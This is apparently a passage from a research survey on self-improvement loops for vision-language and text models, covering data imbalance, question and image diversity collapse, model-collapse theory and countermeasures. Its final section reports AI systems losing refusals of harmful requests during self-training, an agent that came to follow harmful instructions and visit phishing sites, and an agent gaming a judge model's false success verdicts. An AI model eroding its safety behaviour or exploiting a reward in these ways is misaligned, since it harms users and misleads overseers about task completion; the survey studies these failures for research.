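| Before training | 31.18 | 31.18 | 41.66 | 41.66 |
| Ordinary loop | 40.98 | 41.36 | 48.32 | 49.60 |
| Clipping | 41.78 | 42.43 | 49.36 | 47.94 |
| Padding | 42.78 | 42.28 | 49.99 | 51.86 |
| Adaptive resampling | 42.47 | 41.96 | 49.11 | 49.08 |
| Guided resampling | 42.33 | 43.94 | 50.84 | 50.03 |

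Padding and guided resampling beat the ordinary loop in all four settings, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. The paper's main reported gain, 3.86 points, matches the average gain from the best remedy in each setting when only the familiar questions are counted. The average over all three benchmarks is 2.3 points.

More balanced data did not always produce a better model. With Qwen2-VL-7B and 16 attempts, padding cut the easiest level's share from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6%. Guided resampling balanced the data less well than padding but scored 1.7 points higher, probably because it adds new solutions instead of copies. Clipping worked best with a cap of four, which scored 42.43, compared with 41.56 for a cap of two and 41.86 for eight. Dropping every question the model always got right gave 41.27, slightly below the ordinary loop, so the easy examples were still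 of some use.

Clipping also made the narrowing of form worse. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify Qwen2-VL-7B's wrong answers on the familiar test. The model skipped the reasoning in 36 of 463 wrong answers after the ordinary loop, 182 of 426 after clipping, and 153 of 415 after guided resampling. Filtering out responses with too little reasoning can help. In another version of the loop, where the model trained on successful corrections of its own failed answers, this filter raised the average score from 42.87 to 44.19.

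Keeping the data from earlier rounds can also restore some variety. Guo and colleagues pooled the samples from all five rounds and trained the original InternVL2.5-4B on them. The resulting model averaged 49.68, compared with 48.13 when the same number of samples came only from the original model and 48.32 after the fifth round of the ordinary loop. With Qwen2-VL-7B, pooling had no advantage over the fifth round (41.33 against 41.36).

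### Unsolved questions and neglected images

Clipping, padding and guided resampling all need at least one correct solution. In *Learn to Think*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B for each question in Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. For more than 40% of the questions, none of the ten answers was correct.

VISTA reuses failed solutions because their early steps are often right even when the answer is wrong. The model rereads a failed solution with the order of the image and question swapped. VISTA finds the first token that is not among the model's five most probable tokens now, and replaces it with the most probable one. It discards everything after that point and has the model complete the solution three times. It then adds the completions that reach the known answer to the training data.

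VISTA also tries to remove solutions that rely too little on the image. A model's attention is a set of weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. In a sample of 100 medical questions, the image made up the largest part of the input but received less than 20% of the attention in most layers as the model began its answer. Like Sharma and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues also found invented details in the reasoning behind correct answers. For each correct solution, they therefore calculate

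S = attention to the image / attention to the image, the question and the system prompt

at a middle layer of the model. The loop drops a solution if its S is more than half a standard deviation below the average for that question.

Attention is only indirect evidence, since a model can attend to four mugs and still count three. But the score S seems to reflect quality, because training on the lowest-scoring solutions gave much worse results than training on the highest-scoring ones.

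The table compares VISTA with a loop that keeps every correct answer. Both retrain the original model in each round, and the scores are averages over two medical tests and Geometry3K:

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, all correct answers | 52.21 | 58.58 | 60.71 | 62.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VISTA | 52.21 | 62.41 | 63.39 | 65.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all correct answers | 62.20 | 63.97 | 66.35 | 66.25 |
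| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VISTA | 62.20 | 66.44 | 67.12 | 68.87 |

For the smaller model, the advantage was largest on Geometry3K, where it reached 37.27 with VISTA and 32.28 without.

Training on imbalanced data can also harm related skills. After one round of training on all correct answers from Geometry3K, the smaller model's Geometry3K score rose from 25.46 to 29.95, but its score on MathVerse, another test of mathematics with diagrams, fell from 17.08 to 15.52. With VISTA, the MathVerse score rose to 21.76.

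The loop can teach a model to use images more, even when some of the training data rely on them only weakly. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on the hardest questions with and without the images. The original model scored about the same either way. After the ordinary loop, the images made a substantial difference to the score, and after the loop with padding, they raised it by 18.8 points.

### When the questions narrow too

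A loop that writes its own questions can also narrow in topic. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues gave RISE a bonus for rare skills, EVE rewards diversity, and Li and colleagues penalised common types of picture in MM-Zero. Without that penalty, MM-Zero's pictures began to narrow in the first round. The most detailed studies of narrowing use text-only models that write and solve mathematical problems. Three of these studies modify R-Zero, which already penalises similarly worded questions.

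Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) followed R-Zero's questioner for five rounds in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. The questioner collapsed to a small set of templates, almost entirely between rounds 1 and 2. The solver's mean score on the new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter one, which put most questions above the loop's upper limit of 0.7. Measures of repeated wording hardly changed, so a developer relying on them would have missed the collapse.

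Vocabulary dropout is meant to prevent this narrowing. It blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary while the questioner writes, except for tokens that the format requires. The blocked tokens change with every batch, so the questioner cannot settle on one fixed sequence of words. With 25% blocked, the larger solver averaged 43.8 over six benchmarks, compared with 39.4 for the ordinary loop and 38.9 before training. The biggest gains came on competition problems, where the margins of error were wide.

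The smaller model's average rose from 38.3 to 39.3 when 15% of the vocabulary was blocked, but fell to 36.5 when 25% was blocked. Dropout also lowered the solver's average by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter questioner wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

Blocking words could just make the questions stranger, so Dineen and colleagues tested the questions outside the loop. They took the final questions from the larger models, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and used them to train a new 4-billion-parameter model. It averaged 41.3 when trained on the dropout questions and 38.2 when trained on the ordinary ones, so the questions themselves had improved.

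Vocabulary dropout does not target any particular topic. Prism, the method that Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, developed, directly rewards the questioner for covering neglected ones. Before training, a program divides about 12,500 existing problems into 128 clusters by meaning. The loop then counts how often the questioner visits each cluster, carries the counts over from round to round, and multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

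1 + 5 × exp(−n/n̄)

where n is the count for the question's cluster and n̄ is the average over all clusters. A question in an unvisited cluster has its reward multiplied by 6, one in an average cluster by 2.8, and one in a cluster with three times the average count by 1.25. A question that is far too easy or too hard earns nothing, however rare its topic.

Prism also rebuilds the questioner from the latest solver in each round, instead of continuing to train the previous questioner, to remove accumulated tendencies and keep the questioner up to date with the solver's abilities. Rebuilding alone didn't help on a test of 500 competition problems. The solver scored 79.60 with R-Zero, 79.12 with rebuilding alone, 80.46 with the coverage reward alone and 81.02 with both. These differences amount to a few problems, although Prism also scored higher than R-Zero on six other benchmarks.

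The effect on the questions was much clearer. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of the 128 clusters. With R-Zero the number dropped to 65, and one cluster held 951 questions, nearly all about dividing one polynomial by another. With Prism the number of clusters rose to 107. This comparison favours Prism somewhat, since it counts the same clusters that the reward uses. Replacing the 5 in the formula with 1 or 8 gave scores below R-Zero's, so the strength of the reward also needed careful tuning.

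Varied questions have little value if they make no sense. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to check samples of R-Zero's questions and found that the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% to 39.5% in five rounds. R-Zero's agreement filter lowered the share further because it favours questions that get mixed answers, and only 27.6% of the questions it accepted in the fifth round were valid.

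One experiment tested how repairing invalid questions affects training. It compared two sets of 1,273 questions that had 766 valid questions in common. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second. Training on the repaired set gave a final average of 49.91 on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the original.

The R-Quest loop checks questions for both validity and novelty. Before the loop starts, the solver trains on examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol until it can reject invalid questions, and it practises this again in every round. The loop rejects a question if more than half of the solver's responses label it invalid. A frozen copy of the original model then compares the question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them is the same task with different wording or numbers, the questioner gets no reward. If a share p of the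 batch is of the same type, a question of that type passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and 6% for p = 0.3. The novelty check therefore removes most of the reward for common types but little of it for rare ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues ran both loops for ten rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 46.17 before training:

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
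| Valid questions, round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49.0% | At least 94.5% |
| Share of the five most common question types, round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Correct majority answers to valid questions, round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Best average score | 49.10, in round 3 | 51.92, in round 10 |
| Average score, round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |

In R-Quest, the validity check mattered more than the novelty check. Without the novelty check, performance declined slightly in the later rounds but stayed above that of the original model, while without the validity check it collapsed. The validity check in RISE was similarly important for a visual loop.

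### Measuring variety

These studies disagree about how varied a loop's data are, partly because they measure variety differently. Self-BLEU, a common measure, compares sequences of words. "How many mugs are there?" and "Count the cups on the table" ask for the same thing but share almost no wording, so Self-BLEU rates them as quite different. In R-Zero's fifth round, grouping problems by wording split the most common type into 22 groups, which weakened the penalty for repeating it.

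Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image, and they can detect more of this repetition. Liang and colleagues measure the variety of the questions about one image as

1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of questions

where the cosine similarity is 1 for two questions whose embeddings point in the same direction. The Vendi score also uses embeddings, but it gives an effective number of distinct questions, to which near-duplicates add little.

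A variety score can also rise while topics disappear. Suppose one round has 100 questions: 60 about counting and 40 that each belong to a different type. The next round has 25 questions of each of four types, so the number of types has fallen from 41 to 4. But another standard measure, the effective number of types, has risen from 2.7 to 4 because no type dominates any longer. This measure is 1/Σp², where p is each type's share of the questions.

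Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found that after nine generations of training on its own text, GPT-2, an early text-only model, used 24% fewer different words in samples of equal length, while a measure of evenness based on Σp² rose. Srivastava recommends reporting several measures that weight rare and common items differently, along with a separate measure of quality. The quality measure matters because training on human text sometimes produced the same pattern while the model improved.

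There are fewer measurements for multimodal loops. *From Blind Spots to Gains* (2026) describes DPE, a loop that diagnoses a vision-language model's weaknesses, then searches for suitable images and edits them. The average distance between questions was 0.764 in the base data and 0.846, 0.866 and 0.85 in the three rounds that followed. The average distance between images was 0.835 in the base data, then 0.847, 0.864 and 0.847. Both stayed above the base data but fell slightly in the last round, and three rounds are too few to tell whether that was the start of a decline.

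### Specialisation or loss

Some narrowing is desirable. If a model used to solve a problem by one good method and three bad ones, dropping the bad ones reduces variety and improves the answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that text-only models lost the most variety on easy tasks with one dominant way of solving them, where the loss probably does little harm. The models' answers became more similar in meaning, while their wording stayed as varied or became more varied.

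Whether the loss matters also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with models trained from it by reinforcement learning, including Vision-R1. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks, with an answer to a question counting as correct in the last column if at least one of four attempts succeeds:

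| Model | One attempt | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 56.5 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| MUPO-Thinker-7B | 51.6 | 58.8 |

Vision-R1 is clearly better than the original model for a user who asks each question once. It might be a worse seed for another round, because the original model finds at least one correct answer to more of the questions over repeated attempts.

The models' reasoning can lose variety very early in training. When Tian and colleagues trained two vision-language models with GRPO, the average distance between the models' lines of reasoning dropped sharply within the first 20 steps. They used a fixed dataset with known answers, so this was not a complete self-improvement loop. But VisPlay trains its solver for 10 or 20 steps per round, so such a loop could lose much of its variety before the second round begins. Majority-vote rewards may speed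 up the loss by favouring the most common answer.

MUPO, the method used to train the third model in the table, changes how GRPO compares answers. It samples 15 answers to each question and sorts them into three groups by the similarity of their reasoning. It then compares each answer only with others in its group, so a common line of reasoning cannot displace a rare one. Only correct answers get a bonus for being far from the other groups, which keeps the model from becoming more varied but less accurate. In a smaller test on five benchmarks, average accuracy was 51.9 with one group, a setup close to ordinary GRPO, and 55.4 with three.

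More variety is not always better. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each new question with 16 others instead of eight, the five most common types made up 16.8% of R-Quest's fourth-round questions, down from 30.0% with eight, but the solver scored lower in every round. They suggest that the stricter check rejected harder versions of familiar problems. Repeated questions about half-hidden mugs may be redundant, or they may train a skill that the solver has not yet learned. Testing the solver on new questions of that type would help to distinguish these cases. If it already answers nearly all of them correctly, training on more of them will teach it little.

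## What happens when models train repeatedly on their own captions and images

A loop can lose variety even when nobody filters its data. Each dataset is a finite sample of what the model can produce, so it leaves some things out by chance, and the next model has no examples to learn them from. Research on model collapse starts from this problem and mostly studies models that train on their predecessors' output without any check on correctness.

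### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

Suppose a model only has to learn how bright photographs are, and brightness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The first model fits a normal distribution to the brightness of n photographs by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those n values most probable. It then draws n new values from the fitted distribution, the second model fits its own distribution to those, and so on.

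The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the values are on average a little closer to it than to the true mean, and the estimate comes out slightly too small. After t rounds,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × σ²

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep about 37%. With n = 10,000, 100 rounds keep 99%. A typical run keeps less than the average, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. With n = 100, half of all runs keep less than about 13% after 100 rounds.

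The fitted mean also drifts. Its expected squared distance from the true mean grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks, reaching about 63% of σ² after 100 rounds. Each run therefore ends with a narrow curve around the wrong centre. In this simple case, the same sampling errors cause both the narrowing and the drift.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but doesn't prevent collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used this corrected estimate and proved that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1, because the errors multiply. If one round raises the variance by 20% and the next lowers it by 20%, the two errors average to zero, but the variance is 96% of what it was.

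Collapse of the whole curve is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of rounds it takes grows roughly in proportion to n. Rare items can disappear much sooner. Suppose that an item appears λ times in the original data and that each model reproduces the frequencies it sees. The probability that the item survives k rounds is about

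1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

A samovar mentioned in only one caption has about a 37% chance of surviving three rounds and a 16% chance of surviving ten. If ten captions mention it, its chance of surviving ten rounds is 82%. These figures are nearly the same whether the dataset has 1,000 captions or a million, because survival depends on how many captions mention the item.

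Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare items early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less. Besides sampling error, neural networks have two other sources of error, because the network may be unable to represent the true distribution and training may not find the best fit. However, a pretrained network can still retain what it learned about samovars after a round in which none appeared, so the formula probably overstates how fast such a model loses rare items.

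### Replacing the data or accumulating them

The bell-curve loop discards its data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each round's output to them. They analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d input features. Each model labels T examples for the next round, with random noise of variance σ² in the labels. If each dataset replaces the last, the error of the t-th model on real data is

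σ²d/(T − d − 1) × t

If the data accumulate, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds there are. By round i, the newest data make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could help by itself. The paper therefore considers a third strategy, in which the latest model generates a dataset as large as the accumulated one but the earlier data are gone. If the first model's error is 0.10, the three strategies compare as follows:

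| Training data in round t | Error of the tenth model | Error as the rounds continue |
|---|---|---|
| T examples from the latest model | 1.00 | Grows in proportion to t |
| t × T examples from the latest model | 0.29 | Keeps growing, but more and more slowly |
| The original T examples and all later ones | 0.15 | Stays below 0.165 |

The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are normally distributed and uncorrelated with equal variances, and that T is at least d + 2. It also assumes that each round's noise is independent of the previous round's, which is doubtful for a multimodal model that makes the same perceptual errors in every round.

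In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, small language models trained on children's stories got worse when each round's generated data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or improved when it was added to the earlier data. They also trained a sequence of image generators, starting with photographs of faces. When generated images replaced the earlier ones, the generators ended up producing essentially one face. When the images accumulated, the error still rose, though much more slowly. The faces continued to differ in major ways, such as gender, but rarer details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

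One form of accumulation uses less compute by keeping all the data but training each model on a fixed-size random sample of it. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the error seems to stabilise in this case too, although nobody has proved that it must.

### What selection changes

Self-improvement loops rarely train on everything they generate. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people choose which outputs to keep. Their example is Midjourney, which generates four images for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. One public training set consists of these enlarged images.

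In their model of this process, people choose among K pictures, and the probability of choosing picture x is

exp(r(x)) / sum of exp(r) over all K pictures

where r is a reward that measures how much people like a picture. The next model then learns the distribution of the chosen pictures. If K is very large, each round multiplies the share of every kind of picture by exp(r) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose that 10% of a model's pictures of mugs are glossy close-ups, and that their reward is 0.5 higher than that of the rest. After ten rounds, close-ups make up 94% of the pictures. People only had to prefer them slightly, but consistently.

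Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the first model's pictures can reach. The loop gains more when its pictures differ more in reward, and selection removes those differences. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. This is the precise sense in which a curated loop can improve the selected quality while eliminating variety.

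Under the theorem, two pictures with the same reward keep their relative shares, so the loop ends with the first model's own mix of top-rated pictures, which need not be identical. If a verifier only separates right answers from wrong ones, all right answers to a question have the same reward, and selection alone would leave their mix unchanged. But the theorem assumes that each model fits its training distribution perfectly. With finite samples, rare solutions can still disappear by chance, and the filter also shifts the data towards easy questions.

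Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the loop kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the generated images within ten rounds. A second reward favoured images that the classifier confidently assigned to any class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A filter that keeps answers with high self-consistency could favour some kinds of question in the same way.

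Mixing in real data limits the effect. With two real images for every generated one, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The paper also proves a limit on how far the model can move from the real data, but only if the generated share of the training data is small enough. That share must be less than a quarter if people choose among four pictures. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data to a CIFAR-10 loop did not protect it from an attacker who manipulated the choices.

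### Ten rounds with an image generator and a captioner

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, ran unfiltered loops with two kinds of multimodal model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws images from text (the paper's tables name version 1.4), and BLIP-2 writes captions for images. Both started from 1,000 photographs with human captions from the MSCOCO dataset and went through ten rounds. Hu and colleagues tried three set-ups:

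- One model trains alone. Stable Diffusion draws an image for each of the 1,000 human captions and trains on the pairs, or BLIP-2 captions the 1,000 photographs and trains on those pairs.
- A frozen model relabels the data. BLIP-2 writes a new caption for each image that Stable Diffusion has drawn, or Stable Diffusion draws a new image for each caption that BLIP-2 has written. Only one of the two models trains.
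- Both models train on the generated pairs, and each relabels data for the other.

For comparison, each model was also trained on the real pairs and, separately, on a fixed set of pairs from the first round. The second comparison separates the effect of recursion from the effect of prolonged training on generated data.

When Stable Diffusion trained alone, the variety of its images fell about four times faster than with real data. Hu and colleagues measured this with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as comparable lists of numbers. The colours became more saturated, background details vanished, and the images matched their captions better according to CLIP. The better match is consistent with the loss of detail, since a picture of four mugs on a table matches the words "four mugs on a table" more closely without background objects such as a window or a newspaper.

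The people in the images changed too. Hu and colleagues had the model draw 100 people in each of ten occupations, without specifying gender, and used a classifier to label each person's gender. After ten rounds, the classifier labelled more of the people as women in most occupations, even some where women were already a large majority, although the training captions contained no gendered words. When Hu and colleagues reduced the saturation of the generated images after each round, the shift largely reversed. They conclude that the model associates saturated colours with women. The classifier might have the same association, in which case the real change may be smaller than the measured one. Either way, nobody had selected for gender or saturation, so this is a clear case of drift.

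By contrast, BLIP-2 used about 200 more distinct tokens on the test images by the tenth round than after training on real captions, and its captions varied more, as measured by CLIP. A developer who tracked only vocabulary or variety would have seen steady improvement, but the captions became less grammatical and their overlap with human captions fell sharply.

The match between captions and images improved at first. It peaked in the third round according to CLIP and in the fifth according to CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones and gives more weight to informative words. Both scores then declined. Hu and colleagues suggest that a few rounds of training on generated data could improve this match. However, CLIP is not very sensitive to grammar, so a caption that lists the right objects in a broken sentence can still score high.

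### Why images narrowed and captions did not

A photograph usually contains far more information than its caption. Hu and colleagues argue that training a model to produce one from the other makes the variety of images and captions more similar. Stable Diffusion was repeatedly trained on images paired with the same short captions, and details missing from the captions gradually disappeared from its images. BLIP-2 received 1,000 real photographs in every round, and their greater variety carried over into its captions.

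The settings for generating the data may also have contributed. Stable Diffusion used a guidance setting that pushes each image towards its caption but reduces variety, and the loop repeated this ten times. BLIP-2 used a temperature of 1, which leaves its word probabilities unchanged, so unlikely words could enter the data and become more probable. The main runs don't separate this explanation from the first.

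Hu and colleagues varied these settings in other runs. Data with an intermediate amount of variety held up best. The settings that gave the best images or captions before the loop also tended to give the best ones after ten rounds. But a test before the loop can miss some benefits. Stable Diffusion generates an image by removing noise in steps, and using more than 50 steps did not change the initial image quality but improved the quality after ten rounds.

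### Frozen partners and partners that also train

The table gives the scores after ten rounds. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human captions, so higher is better.

| Loop | FID of the images | BLEU-4 of the captions |
|---|---|---|
| One model, newest data each round | 253.2 | 0.017 |
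| One model, first-round data throughout | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| One model, data from two generation settings | 241.3 | 0.024 |
| Relabelling by a frozen model | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models train | 312.5 | 0.009 |
| Extra data from a frozen model of the same kind | 194.2 | 0.071 |

The first two rows show that recursion was only part of the problem. Training on the same first-round images for ten rounds gave an FID just 11 points better than the recursive loop. Each round had 2,000 training steps, or 16 passes over the 1,000 images for Stable Diffusion and 32 for BLIP-2. So much training on so few generated examples probably caused much of the damage by itself. Recursion made more difference for the captions, but the BLEU-4 scores are all very low, and the margins of error for the relabelled and unrelabelled loops overlap.

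Relabelling helps partly because it removes a contradiction. Without it, Stable Diffusion has to associate captions it learned from real photographs with its own oversaturated images. A new caption describes what the generated image shows. Putting "#" in front of each old caption also improved the FID, but only by 8 points (from 253.2 to 245.2), compared with 30 for relabelling. The "#" perhaps helped because it let the model distinguish generated images from real ones.

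A frozen BLIP-2 also has the same chance of captioning a given drawing correctly in round ten as at the start. If BLIP-2 first trains on mismatched pairs, it can repeat their errors in its next captions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) theoretically analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In this theory, a model collapses if errors can reach it along some path from a model without a stable source of data. A model that trains only on generated data can avoid collapse if its sources are stable. Relabelling leaves one unstable path open because Stable Diffusion still trains on its own images. This may be why relabelling slowed the decline without stopping it.

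### Do these results apply to filtered loops?

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, an error that grows without limit, a loss of variance and a loss of rare data. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while another counted it as avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising. In Hu and colleagues' work, the images collapsed by losing variance, while the captions got worse without losing variance.

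Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away all earlier data and train only on the latest model's output. They expect future models trained on web data to lose some rare material but not to fail catastrophically. Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. They write that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. But they call collapse inevitable only for models that train without any real data.

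The case for optimism applies only partly to self-improvement loops. Schaeffer and colleagues were considering the pretraining of the largest models, where data accumulate and each model is trained from scratch. Many multimodal loops replace their data each round, continue training from the latest weights and use only thousands of examples. In these respects they are closer to the experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic.

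However, these loops usually run for only a few rounds, and sampling errors take many more to substantially reduce overall variety. In the bell-curve example, three rounds with 10,000 samples reduce the expected variance by 0.03%. So small a loss cannot explain why R-Zero's questions collapsed to a few templates between the first round and the second. Selection can act that fast because it shifts the data in the same direction every round, and a larger sample doesn't weaken it. The theory of curated loops is therefore a better guide to narrowing in a filtered loop than the bell-curve example, although rare items can still disappear by chance within a few rounds.

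A verifier adds information that an unfiltered loop lacks, but only about what it checks. A program that counted mugs would have stopped Stable Diffusion from training on an image of three mugs labelled as four, but would have accepted an oversaturated image of four mugs. Drift can continue in any property the verifier doesn't check. In the chart loop, the program that draws the training images is a stable source.

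Joint training may also work better with filtering. The reader and generator in *Ask, Solve, Generate* improved together, but that loop used real images and a reward, and trained only small adapters. Hu and colleagues' joint loop had no reward or filter and updated all the weights. Their results are a good reason to keep one model frozen in a loop without a reward or filter, but they don't show that joint training must fail in a loop that has one.

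### More models, and other countermeasures

The best scores in Hu and colleagues' table came from mixing in data from a second, frozen model. This was Flux.1, a newer generator, for images and a version of MiniCPM for captions. They attribute the improvement to diversity between models. But the second model was also fixed and probably better than the one in training, and either of these could have helped without diversity. Mixing in images from a closely related version of Stable Diffusion gave most of the improvement that Flux.1 did (an FID of 207.3), which suggests that a fixed source matters a great deal.

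Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested diversity more directly, though only with text. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each round, the models generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided equally among them for the next round of training. None of the models was frozen, and the total amount of data stayed the same.

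With OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, a single model had the best average score over runs of up to three rounds because it had all the data. Over ten rounds, four models did better, and the best number of models rose further when Hodel and West extended the experiment to 20 rounds. With a 350-million-parameter model, a single model collapsed faster, and 16 models were best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most, but using several models was still better in the long run.

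Hodel and West's explanation is that training helps only when the data are closer to the truth than the model already is. A model's own output rarely meets this condition, but a model trained on different text may produce something new. Dividing the data also gives each model less to train on, which limits the damage once the data have become poor. Some of the benefit may come from training on less data rather than from diversity, although their additional tests suggest that not all of it does.

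This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that a second trainable model made matters worse, but the two setups differed. Hodel and West's models all did the same job but had learned from different real texts, so one model's output could dilute another's mistakes. Hu and colleagues' loop had one captioner, which depended on the loop's one image generator, and nothing diluted the errors of either. Several captioners that had learned from different photographs might do better, but neither study tested this.

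Xie and Hu list further countermeasures, including watermarks that identify generated data and stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training set. Watermarks are mainly useful for data from the web, since the developers of a self-improvement loop already know which examples their model produced. Xie and Hu's warning about generation settings is more relevant. Low temperatures and few candidates remove rare outputs before any filtering, and the next model trains on what is left.

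## Unwanted behaviour that passes from one model to the next

In the unfiltered loop with Stable Diffusion, the images matched their captions better while the apparent gender of the people in them shifted. A developer who tracked only the match would have missed the change. A loop can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, or give it a bad habit, while its task scores rise. This can happen in three ways:

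- **Fading:** the model loses an ability, or part of its safety training, because no round exercises it.
- **Reward exploitation:** the reward favours a shortcut, and each round makes the shortcut more common.
- **Hidden transfer:** a trait reaches the next model through data that appear unrelated to it.

### Refusals that fade

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of models before and after self-training on data with no openly harmful content. Several of the models came from Absolute Zero, a text-only loop in which one model writes programming tasks and solves them. All of these models did worse on the safety tests after training. Shao and colleagues also ran the loop on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps, and found that the share of safe answers fell gradually.

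Those models had little safety training to lose. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from text-only models that refused almost every harmful request. They ran 500 steps of Absolute Zero and of EVOL-RL, a loop for mathematical reasoning. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model refused before and after EVOL-RL:

| Model | Before | After |
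|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

The models lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, while their reasoning scores rose. Absolute Zero had a similar effect.

The multimodal evidence comes from SEAgent, a computer-use agent with 7 billion parameters that practises on tasks chosen to match its recent failures. Shao and colleagues found that the agent became less safe in most of the risk categories they tested. In their examples, the original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after the loop it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

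Another possible cause, besides lack of practice, is that these loops teach the model to attempt whatever it receives, because they reward completing tasks and never reward refusing one. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports this explanation. When its agents reused stored records of harmless tasks, attacks succeeded more often with every model tested. However, these agents relied on stored experience and were not retrained.

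Other abilities can fade too, as the chart loop's falling MMMU score showed.

### Shortcuts that each round strengthens

A model that judges its own work can reward its own mistakes. For example, when RISE ran without its validity check, the questioner exploited ambiguous questions, and with short phases Qwen2.5-VL-7B finished more than three points below its starting score. The chart loop's lenient Inspector had a similar weakness, although its verdicts did not directly reward the Painter.

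A separate judge doesn't necessarily prevent unwanted behaviour. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model decided whether an agent had completed an assembly task. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The judge often reported success before the task was complete, and the agent learned to produce the situations that triggered these false reports.

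The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a shortcut specific to multimodal models, in which the model guesses from language and ignores the image. A majority vote can reward this shortcut, as in the white teapot example. A check against known answers can also reward it when the guess happens to be right.

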